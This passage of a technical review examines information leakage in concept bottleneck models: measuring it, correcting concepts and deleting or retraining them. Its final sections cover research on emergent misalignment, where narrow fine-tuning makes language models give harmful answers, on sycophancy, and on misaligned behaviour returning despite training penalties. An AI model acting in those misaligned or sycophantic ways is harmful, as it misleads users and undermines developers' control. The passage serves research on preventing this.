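*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises apples using the concepts "red" and "edible". An apple and a cherry are both red and edible, so if the exact scores still distinguish them, the model has task leakage. If the "red" unit gives higher scores to red things that are edible, the model has inter-concept leakage, and overwriting the "edible" unit leaves a partial copy of that concept in "red". The paper argues that task leakage can be useful if well controlled,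 but inter-concept leakage is always undesirable. Espinosa Zarlenga also defends some leakage as benign.

### Incomplete concept lists and side channels

A model computes its scores from the input, so they can't reveal more about the answer than the input does:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) ≤ I(Y; input | C)

If the true concepts fully determine the answer, the right-hand side is zero and task leakage is impossible. The less they determine it, the more a model gains by encoding extra information in its concept scores.

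Mahinpei and colleagues built a task where they could calculate how well the named concepts alone predict the answer. Three independent concepts are each present half the time, and the answer is yes if at least two are present. Given only two of the concepts, the answer is certain when they agree and equally likely to be yes or no when they differ. Half of the "yes" cases have both of these concepts and half have one, while half of the "no" cases have one and half have neither. A random "yes" case therefore ties with a random "no" case a quarter of the time and otherwise ranks above it. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.875. A jointly trained CBM with units for only those two concepts reached 0.999. Each unit's score also predicted the missing concept, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

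One response is to add a side channel for the missing information, so that the model doesn't encode it in the named units. But when Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled unit, it didn't consistently pick up the missing concept, and it sometimes held information about the two named ones. The named units also still held information about other concepts. Even when all three concepts had labelled units, each unit predicted the other two concepts with an AUROC above 0.6.

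A side channel gives a deleted concept another way to influence the answer, though it also makes it obvious that the answer depends on more than the named concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that side channels improve accuracy but make the model harder to interpret and harder to correct by editing its concepts.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate task leakage directly from its definition:

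I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, Y. One classifier is trained to predict Y from the true concepts, and a second to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. Each classifier's average log loss, which penalizes giving the correct answer a low probability, estimates one of the two terms. If the scores add no information about Y, the second classifier has no advantage.

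The estimate's accuracy depends on how good the classifiers are. Makonnen and colleagues tested it mainly on artificial data, where they could set the amount of leakage to 30 different levels. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, most reliably with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true leakage.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, take a different approach. Their LEAK score rests on the idea that concepts barely related to the task should barely help to predict it. They sort the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers on the first concept alone, two more on the first two concepts, and so on up to all k. One of each pair uses the true values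 and the other uses the model's scores. The gap is the amount by which the scores give the higher F1:

LEAK = average of max(gap, 0) / (1 − average F1 from true values)

Suppose there are three concepts. The true values give F1 scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 as the list grows, and the model's scores give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.05, and the last counts as zero. The average gap is 0.17, and the average F1 from the true values is 0.63. LEAK is therefore 0.17 / (1 − 0.63), or about 0.45.

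A standard CBM trained on human labels scored 0.10 on bird species, 0.18 on artificial images of simple objects, and 0.41 on CelebA faces, where the task was to predict gender from the other 39 attributes. Even with all 39 included, a linear classifier predicted gender better from the model's attribute scores than from the true attributes, so the scores held information about gender that the named attributes did not.

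Debole and colleagues also tested CBMs whose concept labels came not from people but from vision-language models, which match images with text. Their LEAK values were between 0.42 and 0.99 on the faces and 0.01 or 0.02 on the birds. The bird units may still have leaked, because LEAK compares the concept scores with the true values, and a unit that predicts its own concept badly can lose as much useful information as it leaks. One of the models with a LEAK of 0.01 identified species with an F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.69 for the standard CBM. Makonnen and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because both of its classifiers receive the true concepts. LEAK can also miss leakage that only a nonlinear classifier could use.

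Neither measure shows which concept leaked into which unit. The oracle impurity score (OIS) measures inter-concept leakage by comparing how well each unit predicts every concept with how well the true concepts predict each other. A perfect model scores 0. All three measures need true concept labels, so none can identify unlabelled information.

### Rounding the scores

The easiest remedy is independent training. Because h learns only from true labels, it never learns to decode the extra information in g's scores. But g is the same network as in sequential training, so its scores still contain that information, and a new classifier trained on them could use it. Independent training also does not ensure that a unit responds to the right part of the image. When Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the "wing pattern" unit, the map covered the whole bird after both joint and independent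 training, although they caution that such maps may not suit bottleneck models well.

Independent training also lowers accuracy. In the bird experiments in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), a CBM with ordinary scores identified 70.8% of the birds after joint training and 63.9% after independent training.

A hard concept bottleneck model (CBM) rounds each concept score to yes or no before using the scores to predict the answer. When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment with odd and even digits, accuracy was 67.3% with unrounded scores and 50.5% with rounded ones. But rounding also discards real uncertainty about whether a concept is present. In another of their datasets, one answer was correct exactly when the concept could not be judged from the input. Accuracy was 99.7% with unrounded scores and 51.9% with rounded ones.

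To recover that uncertainty, Lockhart and colleagues ran the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each result, and passed on the share of runs that came out as yes. This raised accuracy on the ambiguous data to 95.2% and left it at 50.2% on the digits. They count this as uncertainty without leakage. By the mutual-information definition it is still task leakage, because the true concept doesn't help to predict the answer in that dataset. Whether it is objectionable depends on whether a user who reads "bone spur: 50%" expects the model to use its uncertainty as evidence.

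Rounding is also less effective when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with arbitrary ones, each of which recorded only which side of a random boundary an image fell on. They then predicted whether a digit was odd or even:

| Random concepts | Rounded | Ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

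Yes-or-no concept answers can together reveal information beyond the named concepts, just as weak proxies can together reveal a deleted attribute. The bird dataset's 112 concepts can carry up to 112 bits, and naming one of 200 species takes fewer than 8, so a hard bottleneck that wide has ample room for a hidden species label.

### Letting concepts depend on each other

Hard CBMs may also lose accuracy for a reason unrelated to leakage. According to *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, training h on probabilities improves its answers but corrupts the concept predictions. The paper attributes the difference in performance to an insufficient list of concepts and a concept predictor that is too simple.

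The second cause is that a standard CBM predicts each concept separately. Suppose a bird's wings are either black or white, and a blurred photograph makes each equally likely, so two separate units each output 50%. If h treats these as independent, it assigns a 25% chance to the wings being both colours and 25% to their being neither. An autoregressive CBM predicts the concepts one after another, using earlier predictions as input, so after predicting black it can rule out white. It can therefore represent which combinations are possible without encoding that information in the scores.

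In experiments by Galliamov and colleagues, this model correctly identified 76.1% of the birds, compared with 65.0% for a jointly trained hard CBM and 70.8% for an ordinary CBM. Its OIS was 3.9%, compared with 4.3% for the hard CBM and 4.7% for the ordinary one, so its advantage was mostly in accuracy rather than in cleaner units.

### Penalising extra information

Concept whitening, an earlier method, tries to make the units statistically unrelated by removing the correlations between them during training. Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of three concepts from every part of the whitened representation, partly because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. Linear guardedness doesn't rule out this kind of dependence either.

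Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the fault lies in the training objective. It requires each unit to contain its concept but never forbids anything else. They add a penalty on what a unit reveals about the input beyond its concept, I(Ĉⱼ; input | Cⱼ). For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to penalising the squared distance between the unit's value (before conversion to a probability) and a fixed target:

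γ (Ĉⱼ − target)², where the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent

If every image with bone spurs produced exactly 3, the unit could carry no other information about the image. The method also adds random noise to each unit, which obscures any small differences that remain. The weight γ sets how strict the bottleneck is.

To test this, they left some known properties off the concept list and measured how much the units revealed about them. Leakage in the table is the share of the uncertainty about those properties that the units remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal. In Shapes3D, a set of artificial scenes, the task was to name an object's shape, and the omitted properties were the floor and wall colours. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories.

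| Model | Shapes3D, leakage / accuracy | CIFAR-10, leakage / accuracy | Birds, leakage / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 18.1% / 100.0% | 18.5% / 73.8% | 3.8% / 77.6% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 18.4% / 29.7% | 18.2% / 68.9% | 3.9% / 75.5% |
| Penalty, low γ | 2.5% / 100.0% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 3.4% / 78.3% |
| Penalty, medium γ | 0.2% / 32.2% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 2.8% / 77.4% |
| Penalty, high γ | 0.0% / 30.1% | 17.6% / 70.5% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

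On Shapes3D, the standard CBM's perfect accuracy came largely from information that its concepts don't name. Accuracy fell to 30% without this leakage, but was still 100% with a little of it, when the units removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty. So a low leakage score doesn't guarantee that leakage has little effect on the answers.

The autoregressive CBM was just as inaccurate on Shapes3D, although its units leaked as much as the standard model's. It rounds the scores after the units compute them, so the extra information stays in the units but can't affect the answer. That would be enough for someone who cares what the model uses, but not for someone who plans to share the units' raw values.

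The standard units also held information irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, for example, they removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation. The penalty reduced this to zero even at its lowest setting, presumably because keeping the information didn't help with the task.

The penalty worked much less well on photographs. At its strictest, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.3 points and leakage by less than one point. For birds, it lowered accuracy by 4.1 points and leakage by 1.4 points, slightly more than the typical variation of about one point between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult for varied images. They suggest combining the penalty with a side channel, so that the named units stay free of leakage and the model keeps its accuracy.

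Galliamov and colleagues report a penalty that appears to have no drawbacks. They penalise the total information that the concept layer holds about the input, rather than each unit's surplus, and reward information about the concepts and the answer. They applied two versions to six kinds of CBM. The table shows one version's results on birds, with OIS as a percentage. The last column is for models without the half of the concepts that best predicted the species.

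| Model | Accuracy, before → after penalty | OIS, all concepts | OIS, best half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint training | 65.0% → 65.4% | 4.3 → 2.6 | 15.7 → 12.7 |
| Ordinary scores, joint training | 70.8% → 72.7% | 4.7 → 2.0 | 16.3 → 13.3 |
| Autoregressive | 76.1% → 77.7% | 3.9 → 2.8 | 14.2 → 11.0 |

Removing the most useful concepts more than tripled the OIS in every row, with or without the penalty. This supports the view that incomplete concept lists cause leakage. Even with the penalty, a model missing half its concepts leaked far more than an unpenalised model with all of them.

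The two sets of results may be compatible, because the penalties and measures differ. OIS detects information about other named concepts, while Almudévar and colleagues measured information about properties missing from the list. Galliamov and colleagues' objective still rewards anything in the scores that helps to predict the answer, whether or not a named concept accounts for it, so the model could keep its task leakage along with its accuracy. How the penalty works is also unclear, because in some cases the penalised CBMs held more information about the input than the unpenalised ones, although the penalty should reduce that information. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that standard CBMs compress their inputs too indiscriminately and lose useful information along with the noise.

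## Does changing a bottleneck concept have the intended effect?

Overwriting one unit of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) changes only that unit. If a radiologist sets the "bone spur" unit to absent, the other units and any side channel keep their values, so the second half of the network may receive a combination that never occurred in training. The radiologist may therefore not get the grade they expect, the one the model would give if the X-ray had shown no bone spur.

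### Correcting one concept at a time

Suppose concepts A and B always occur together in the training data, and the right answer is 1 when they are present and 0 when they are absent. A predictor that computes 3A − 2B fits this data perfectly, and so does one that averages A and B. The model then wrongly detects both concepts in an image that has neither, and a user corrects them in turn:

| Step | A | B | 3A − 2B | Error |
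|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After correcting A | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| After correcting both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of A and B would have given 1, then 0.5, then 0. The training data fits both formulas equally well, because they differ only when A and B disagree.

Koh and colleagues avoided some of these combinations in their bird experiments by correcting related attributes together, so that specifying the wing colour set every wing colour unit at once. In their sequential and joint models, the units held unbounded raw scores, so they set a unit to the 95th percentile of its training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Corrections helped most after independent training, where the second half of the network had learned from true concept values. In one X-ray model, trained jointly with little weight on concept accuracy, replacing the predicted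 concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that no single value is right for a corrected unit, because a leaky unit's score also depends on other things in the image, and overwriting it erases that information. In their tests, standard concept bottleneck models (CBMs) sometimes made more errors when several concepts were corrected. Their penalised models, whose units stay near one fixed target when a concept is present and another when it is absent, gained the most from corrections at low and medium penalties.

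Another approach is to update related concepts automatically, which can save users from correcting them one by one. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) treats the concept scores as jointly normally distributed, so a change to A shifts B by Cov(A, B)/Var(A) times as much. If that ratio is 0.8, raising A's score by 2 raises B's by 1.6. But according to *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), existing methods don't pass such updates on to a side channel that depends on the corrected concept.

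### When true values make the answer worse

These failures are hard to study on real photographs, because the concept labels contain mistakes and nobody knows exactly how the concepts determine the answer. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on known body parts. They corrected the concepts that the models were unsure of, up to a limit for each robot. The table shows accuracy with error-free corrections. The energy-based model learns to detect concepts and predict the answer together. The automatic labels come from CLIP, a network that matches images with text.

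| Model and concept list | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, the concepts that determine the type | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Energy-based model, the same concepts | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| CBM, automatically labelled concepts | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Energy-based model, automatically labelled concepts | 83.8% | 66.2% | 63.1% | 72.9% |

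With the right concepts, the standard CBM got nearly all the available benefit from a single correction per robot. The energy-based model did slightly worse after a few corrections and better after all of them, but the initial drop was not much larger than the variation between runs. With automatically labelled concepts, corrections seriously harmed both models.

To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each score with the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. Rounding changed none of the answers, yet accuracy fell by about as much as it did after real corrections. The models had been using extra information in the exact scores, and overwriting a score removed that information whether or not the new value was true.

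People also make mistakes when they correct a model. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised the standard CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% when limited to one correction per robot, but only to 86.0% when correcting everything. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time lowered accuracy to 83.6%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

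### Can leakage be benign?

Correcting the listed concepts can't supply one that is missing from the list. In another version of the robot experiment, the list lacked the foot shapes of 40% of the test robots. Even with every listed concept corrected, the standard CBM classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists nearly always have such gaps, so a model needs some leakage to be accurate. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that each concept's representation, Ĉᵢ, splits into a part that a correction overwrites, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ. In a CBM with a side channel, C̄ᵢ is the named unit and Rᵢ is the side channel, which all concepts share. C is the set of true concept values, R is the set of all remainders, and the subscript −i means every concept except i.

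Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; input | C)

Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the remainder contains all the information the input provides about the answer beyond what the named concepts provide. For example, if a model identifies animals from a list of concepts that omits "scales", the remainder has to contain the information that "scales" would have added.

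Localisation means that the overwritten part adds as much information about the answer, given the rest of the bottleneck, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts. Suppose "stripes" helps to identify an animal even when the other concepts are known, but the side channel holds a full copy of the "stripes" information. The "stripes" unit then adds nothing, so the condition fails, and a user could correct the unit without changing the answer.

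To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the task error after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = average of loss(f(bottleneck with all concepts corrected), Y)

Here f is the half of the model that computes the answer. With the usual log loss, the lowest possible L_int for a given remainder is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once C and R are known. This equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The first term depends only on the data, so lowering the loss means raising the information that R adds, which is what sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that corrections are already localised and that f is flexible enough to use everything in the bottleneck.

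Localisation is harder to train for directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it emerges anyway, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected unit is simpler than re-encoding the concept elsewhere. As evidence, he applied L_int to 22 neurons in an ordinary network without training them to predict concepts. Correcting these neurons improved the network's answers, and the neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81.

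His main example uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. He compared a leaky model, trained with 500 side-channel units and L_int, with an independently trained CBM that had no side channel. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds and the CBM 47.6%, though their average concept AUROCs were almost the same (0.937 and 0.939). With several concepts corrected, the leaky model was also more accurate than the CBM with all 22 corrected.

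He then compared the five bottleneck units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model trained with L_int shared 4.31 of the five with the non-leaky model, about the same as two non-leaky models trained from different starting points (4.45). The leaky model trained without L_int shared 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model trained with L_int uses the named concepts much as a non-leaky one does.

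That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The 500 side-channel units can each have a small weight and still dominate the prediction together, as weak proxies can. They presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Their values also have no fixed range, whereas the concept units stay between 0 and 1, so a smaller weight need not mean less influence. The evidence that the model responds to corrections is more direct, but Koh and colleagues raised a caveat about this version of the data. All birds of a species share the same concept labels, so a correction describes the typical member of the species rather than the bird in the photograph. This makes corrections look more helpful than they would be in practice.

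L_int also worked less well when the leaked information was in the units that users overwrite. On a set of animal photographs, using 9 of 85 concepts, jointly trained CBMs without a side channel started more accurate than the non-leaky model, but they became less accurate as more concepts were corrected.

### How a true value can do unlimited harm

The reply came four months later from Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the authors. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as the change in average task loss:

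harm(S) = loss after correcting S − loss before any correction

If S contains every named concept, a positive value is endpoint harm. If it contains only some of them, it is partial harm.

They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds. The proof uses an example with two independent coin flips, a named concept C and a hidden factor U. The answer is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The concept detector is wrong with a small probability p. The side channel stores 1 if U differs from the *detected* concept and 0 if they match, so the predictor has to compare the side channel with the concept unit to recover U.

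Take b = 10 and an input with C = 1 and U = 1, so the right answer is 11. If the detector wrongly outputs 0, the side channel holds 1, because 0 and U differ. The table shows what happens when a user corrects the concept:

| | Concept unit | Side channel | Recovered U | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

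The correction fixes the small part of the answer but makes the large part wrong, because the side channel still refers to the old value. The average squared error rises from p to b²p. With p = 1% and b = 10, it rises from 0.01 to 1, while the shortfall in sufficiency is only 0.08 bits. A larger b increases the error without affecting either condition.

The theorem proves less about practice than "arbitrarily harmful" may suggest. Correcting the concept leaves the share of wrong predictions at p and only makes the errors larger. Increasing b also widens the range of possible answers, so the added error never exceeds 4p times the variance of Y, or 4% of it in this example. L_int would also discourage this particular model, because a side channel that stored U would give no error after correction.

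The theorem leaves part of Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier position intact. He had already written that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because these also depend on how the predictor uses the bottleneck. The theorem gives a concrete case of that failure. The experiments challenge his proposal more seriously because they involve models trained with L_int.

### Harm partway through a series of corrections

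L_int tests a model only when every concept has its true value, but a user facing dozens of concepts will probably correct a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second loss for single steps. During training, they pick a random set of concepts that are already corrected, correct one more, and penalise any increase in the task loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

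This penalty updates the side channel and the predictor but not the concept detector. If it also updated the detector, the model could reduce the penalty by changing its concept predictions instead of learning to handle corrections.

The first test of both losses used artificial data with five named concepts and covered all 120 orders of correction. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a state worse than the starting point. L_int removed the endpoint harm but not the partial harm, and adding L_mono cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. When the hidden concepts mattered more to the answer, endpoint harm was greater and more orders were harmful, but the largest partial harm did not grow.

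The experiment on bird photographs used 80 lists of 50 concepts. Three models were trained on each list, all with a side channel of 32 units, and 512 random orders of correction were then tested. With L_int alone, 91.2% of these orders included at least one harmful intermediate state. Adding L_mono reduced this to 51.4%. Accuracy before any correction was about 78% for all three kinds of model.

Most of the harm was tiny, however. A path counted as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate step exceeded its starting value by more than 0.00000001. The largest increase on the sampled paths averaged 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both losses. An increase of 0.0054 is equivalent to the probability of the right species falling from 60% to 59.7%. The 93% reduction in the largest harm is therefore better evidence for L_mono than the number of harmful paths, though the harm was already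 small without L_mono. These figures are based on averages over all the test photographs, so they could hide larger harm to individual predictions.

The experiment may also understate what L_int can do. Verghese and colleagues gave it a weight of 1 on the birds, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga tried several weights and chose 5 for his model with a side channel. Verghese and colleagues also labelled concepts for each photograph instead of each species, which is more realistic but makes the true values less informative about the answer. The two sets of results are compatible, because a leaky model can benefit from having all its concepts corrected and still get slightly worse partway through.

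### From correcting to deleting

Correcting a concept sets it to its true value for each input, while deleting it sets it to the same value for every input. The two are the same when the model has detected something that isn't there, such as the barbershop sign in the example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. A correction makes little difference where the detector was already right, which was about 97% of the time in Koh and colleagues' bird models. A deletion also overwrites correct detections, so it can create unfamiliar combinations far more often. In the coin-flip example, corrections cause problems only in the 1% of cases where the detector is wrong. Setting the concept unit to 0 for every input makes the predictor recover the wrong U whenever the detected concept is 1, which is half the time.

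Deletion can also reverse a concept's influence instead of removing it. In the formula 3A − 2B, images with both concepts get 1 and images with neither get 0. If an engineer fixes A at 0, the first group gets −2 and the second still gets 0. B's negative term was offsetting part of A's effect, and now it acts alone. L_int and L_mono don't protect against this, because they train the model on true and predicted values, never on a neutral value that is the same for every image.

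Corrections are more informative about deletion when they have no effect. If giving the model the true value of a badly predicted concept barely changes its answers, the model is probably relying on other information, and deleting the concept's unit is unlikely to prevent that. In Verghese and colleagues' bird models trained with L_int alone, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss by only 0.0019. This suggests that the models relied mostly on the side channel, although gains on some photographs may have cancelled losses on others. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also treats a weak response to corrections as a sign that a model bypasses its bottleneck, but cautions that the response does not directly measure leakage.

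A strong response to changing a concept doesn't show that deleting the concept would remove it from the model, because the model may hold a second copy that it isn't using. Skirzyński and colleagues found information of this kind in a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. For robots with unlisted foot shapes, every named foot concept was false, yet a probe trained on such robots could tell with 99% accuracy from these lists whether their feet were pointed or flat. The model itself made little use of this information.

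Benign leakage also allows such copies, because localisation concerns only the information a concept provides about the task. If a concept adds nothing to the prediction once the other concepts are known, the side channel can contain a perfect copy of it without violating either condition. The copy would be harmless to someone correcting the model, but it could expose a patient's chest tube that the hospital had promised to hide.

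A drop in accuracy after deletion is also ambiguous, because overwriting a unit removes any other information its score contained. Rounding the unit to the model's yes-or-no prediction, as in the robot experiment, provides a baseline. If rounding lowers accuracy by 8 points and deletion lowers it by 10, most of the loss probably comes from removing the leaked information rather than the concept itself.

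## Can training keep a model from relying on substitutes?

Retraining a concept bottleneck model (CBM) after a deletion can repair weights that were useful only in combination with the deleted unit, but it also increases reliance on anything that predicts the answer in the training data. Suppose a bird classifier has lost its "forest" concept. In the training photographs, "bamboo" alone identifies the species 90% of the time and beak shape 85% of the time. In photographs taken elsewhere, bamboo is useless, while beak shape still works 85% of the time. Ordinary retraining favours bamboo because it is the better predictor in the training photographs, which don't show that it fails elsewhere.

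### Retraining a concept bottleneck

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) observed this kind of substitution on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. One of their models scored images against text concepts and combined the scores in a linear layer. Its five most important concepts for water birds included "harbor" and "lake", and those for land birds included "forest" and "tree". After the researchers deleted the background concepts and retrained the linear layer on the same photographs, "water" entered the top five for water birds and "bamboo" entered the top five for land birds. Both substitutes had been available from the start, since the concept scores had not changed.

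Their remedy, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change what training rewards:

1. The original model scores every training image for the deleted concepts.
2. CBDebug weights the images so that these scores no longer predict the answer. It shuffles the answers to break the link, then trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs of scores and answers from real ones. If the classifier gives a real pair a probability η of being shuffled, that image gets the weight η / (1 − η).
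3. It adds deleted concepts to some images, mostly those with low weights, and keeps the correct answer the same. A water bird on a lake might get a patch of bamboo.

For example, suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 90% of each kind have the matching background:

| Background | Share of real data | Share after shuffling | η | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the bird | 90% | 50% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
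| Does not match | 10% | 50% | 0.83 | 5 |

With these weights, matching and mismatched backgrounds count equally, so the background doesn't help predict the bird. Bamboo stops helping too, even if nobody marked it for deletion, as long as it predicts the bird only through the kind of background that the deleted concepts measure. A cue that those concepts don't capture would still help.

Six graduate students chose which concepts to delete. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the text model and for PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs, and the misleading cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

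| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Text model, Waterbirds | Text model, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Weighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone hurt the text model, which used only 10 to 30 concepts and had made little use of the helpful ones. Deletion slightly helped PIP-Net, which used 100 to 200 concepts. Ordinary retraining seemed to undo most of that gain, though these differences are no larger than the variation between sessions. CBDebug's advantage on the text model is much larger, but its results on Waterbirds also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

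The method depends on someone choosing the right concepts. Average agreement between the students was 98% for PIP-Net's bird patches but only 51% for the text model's bird concepts. When a language model chose the concepts for a classifier of blond and dark hair, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while ordinary retraining raised it to 22.2%. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

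### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Weighting also needs counterexamples. If every water bird in the data had a water background, there would be no mismatched images to give more weight to. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant for language models in this position. It leaves the training data alone and blocks the unwanted concept inside the model while the model learns:

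1. **Find directions.** Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, run the old and new versions on the same text, and subtract one set of representations from the other. The main directions in which these differences vary are the candidates. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can serve instead.
2. **Judge them.** A person or a language model reads the passages on which each candidate is most active and decides whether it represents the unwanted concept.
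3. **Fine-tune again from the original model.** At several layers, project the chosen directions out of every representation: X′ = X − QQᵀX, where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted concept.
4. **Remove the projection** before anyone uses the model.

The projection is part of the network during training, so it blocks gradients as well as information. The model can't reduce its training loss by using those directions at those layers. CAFT removes the incentive to rely on the concept during fine-tuning, but it doesn't delete the concept, since the finished model has no projection. It can therefore be used to control behaviour but doesn't help with privacy.

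Casademunt and colleagues tried CAFT on three tasks. In one, the training data contained biased gender cues that the model could learn instead of the intended rule. Another used pairs of multiple-choice questions, where the model had to learn which question of the pair to answer. An early version of the method succeeded in 10 of 16 such cases. The count alone doesn't show whether the six failures happened because the model relied on a substitute, because the first two steps missed part of the concept, or because the projection removed something the intended solution needed.

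The third task was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT reduced misaligned answers tenfold without changing the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier is often a simpler remedy.

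*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) independently tested CAFT in nine set-ups, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. The training data in each set-up displayed one wanted and one unwanted trait. In one, the data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming generally misaligned. The test needs a wanted trait because a method that stopped the model from learning anything would also prevent misalignment.

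On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best methods, although the confidence intervals were wide. The researchers developed one of those better methods, which attaches a temporary module that already has the unwanted trait, so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. A random module of the same size had almost no effect. In one set-up, three versions of the researchers' method were the only methods that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

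CAFT's failure there is not clear evidence of substitution. Riché and colleagues considered only five candidate directions at each of three layers. They removed only those that a language model scored at least 70 out of 100 for relevance, so they removed nothing at a layer where no candidate passed. They also departed from the original procedure by taking the candidates from a model trained only on the unwanted trait.

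### How blocked behaviour returns

A related method provides more direct evidence of substitution. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice and looked for SAE features whose activity had changed. They kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features:

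loss = task loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, h_k − h_k^original)²

Here h_k is the activity of feature k, and h_k^original is its activity in an unchanged copy of the model given the same text. The penalty is zero unless fine-tuning raises a feature's activity above its original level. For features that fine-tuning had weakened, the sign is reversed.

After one pass through the data, ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated questions. A strong penalty cut this to 2.8%, though 12% of answers became incoherent. On average across six kinds of harmful training data, a weaker penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, increased incoherence by 2.7 percentage points and worsened performance on the narrow task by 4%. The choice of features mattered, since penalising random features, or simply those whose activity had changed most, reduced misalignment only partially or not at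 all.

With more training passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations: the SAE features had changed their meaning, the layers after the penalty had learned to work around it, or the model was using other directions at the same layer. The SAE still reconstructed the representations well, which counts against the first explanation. Misalignment also returned when they froze every later layer, so the second can't fully explain the return.

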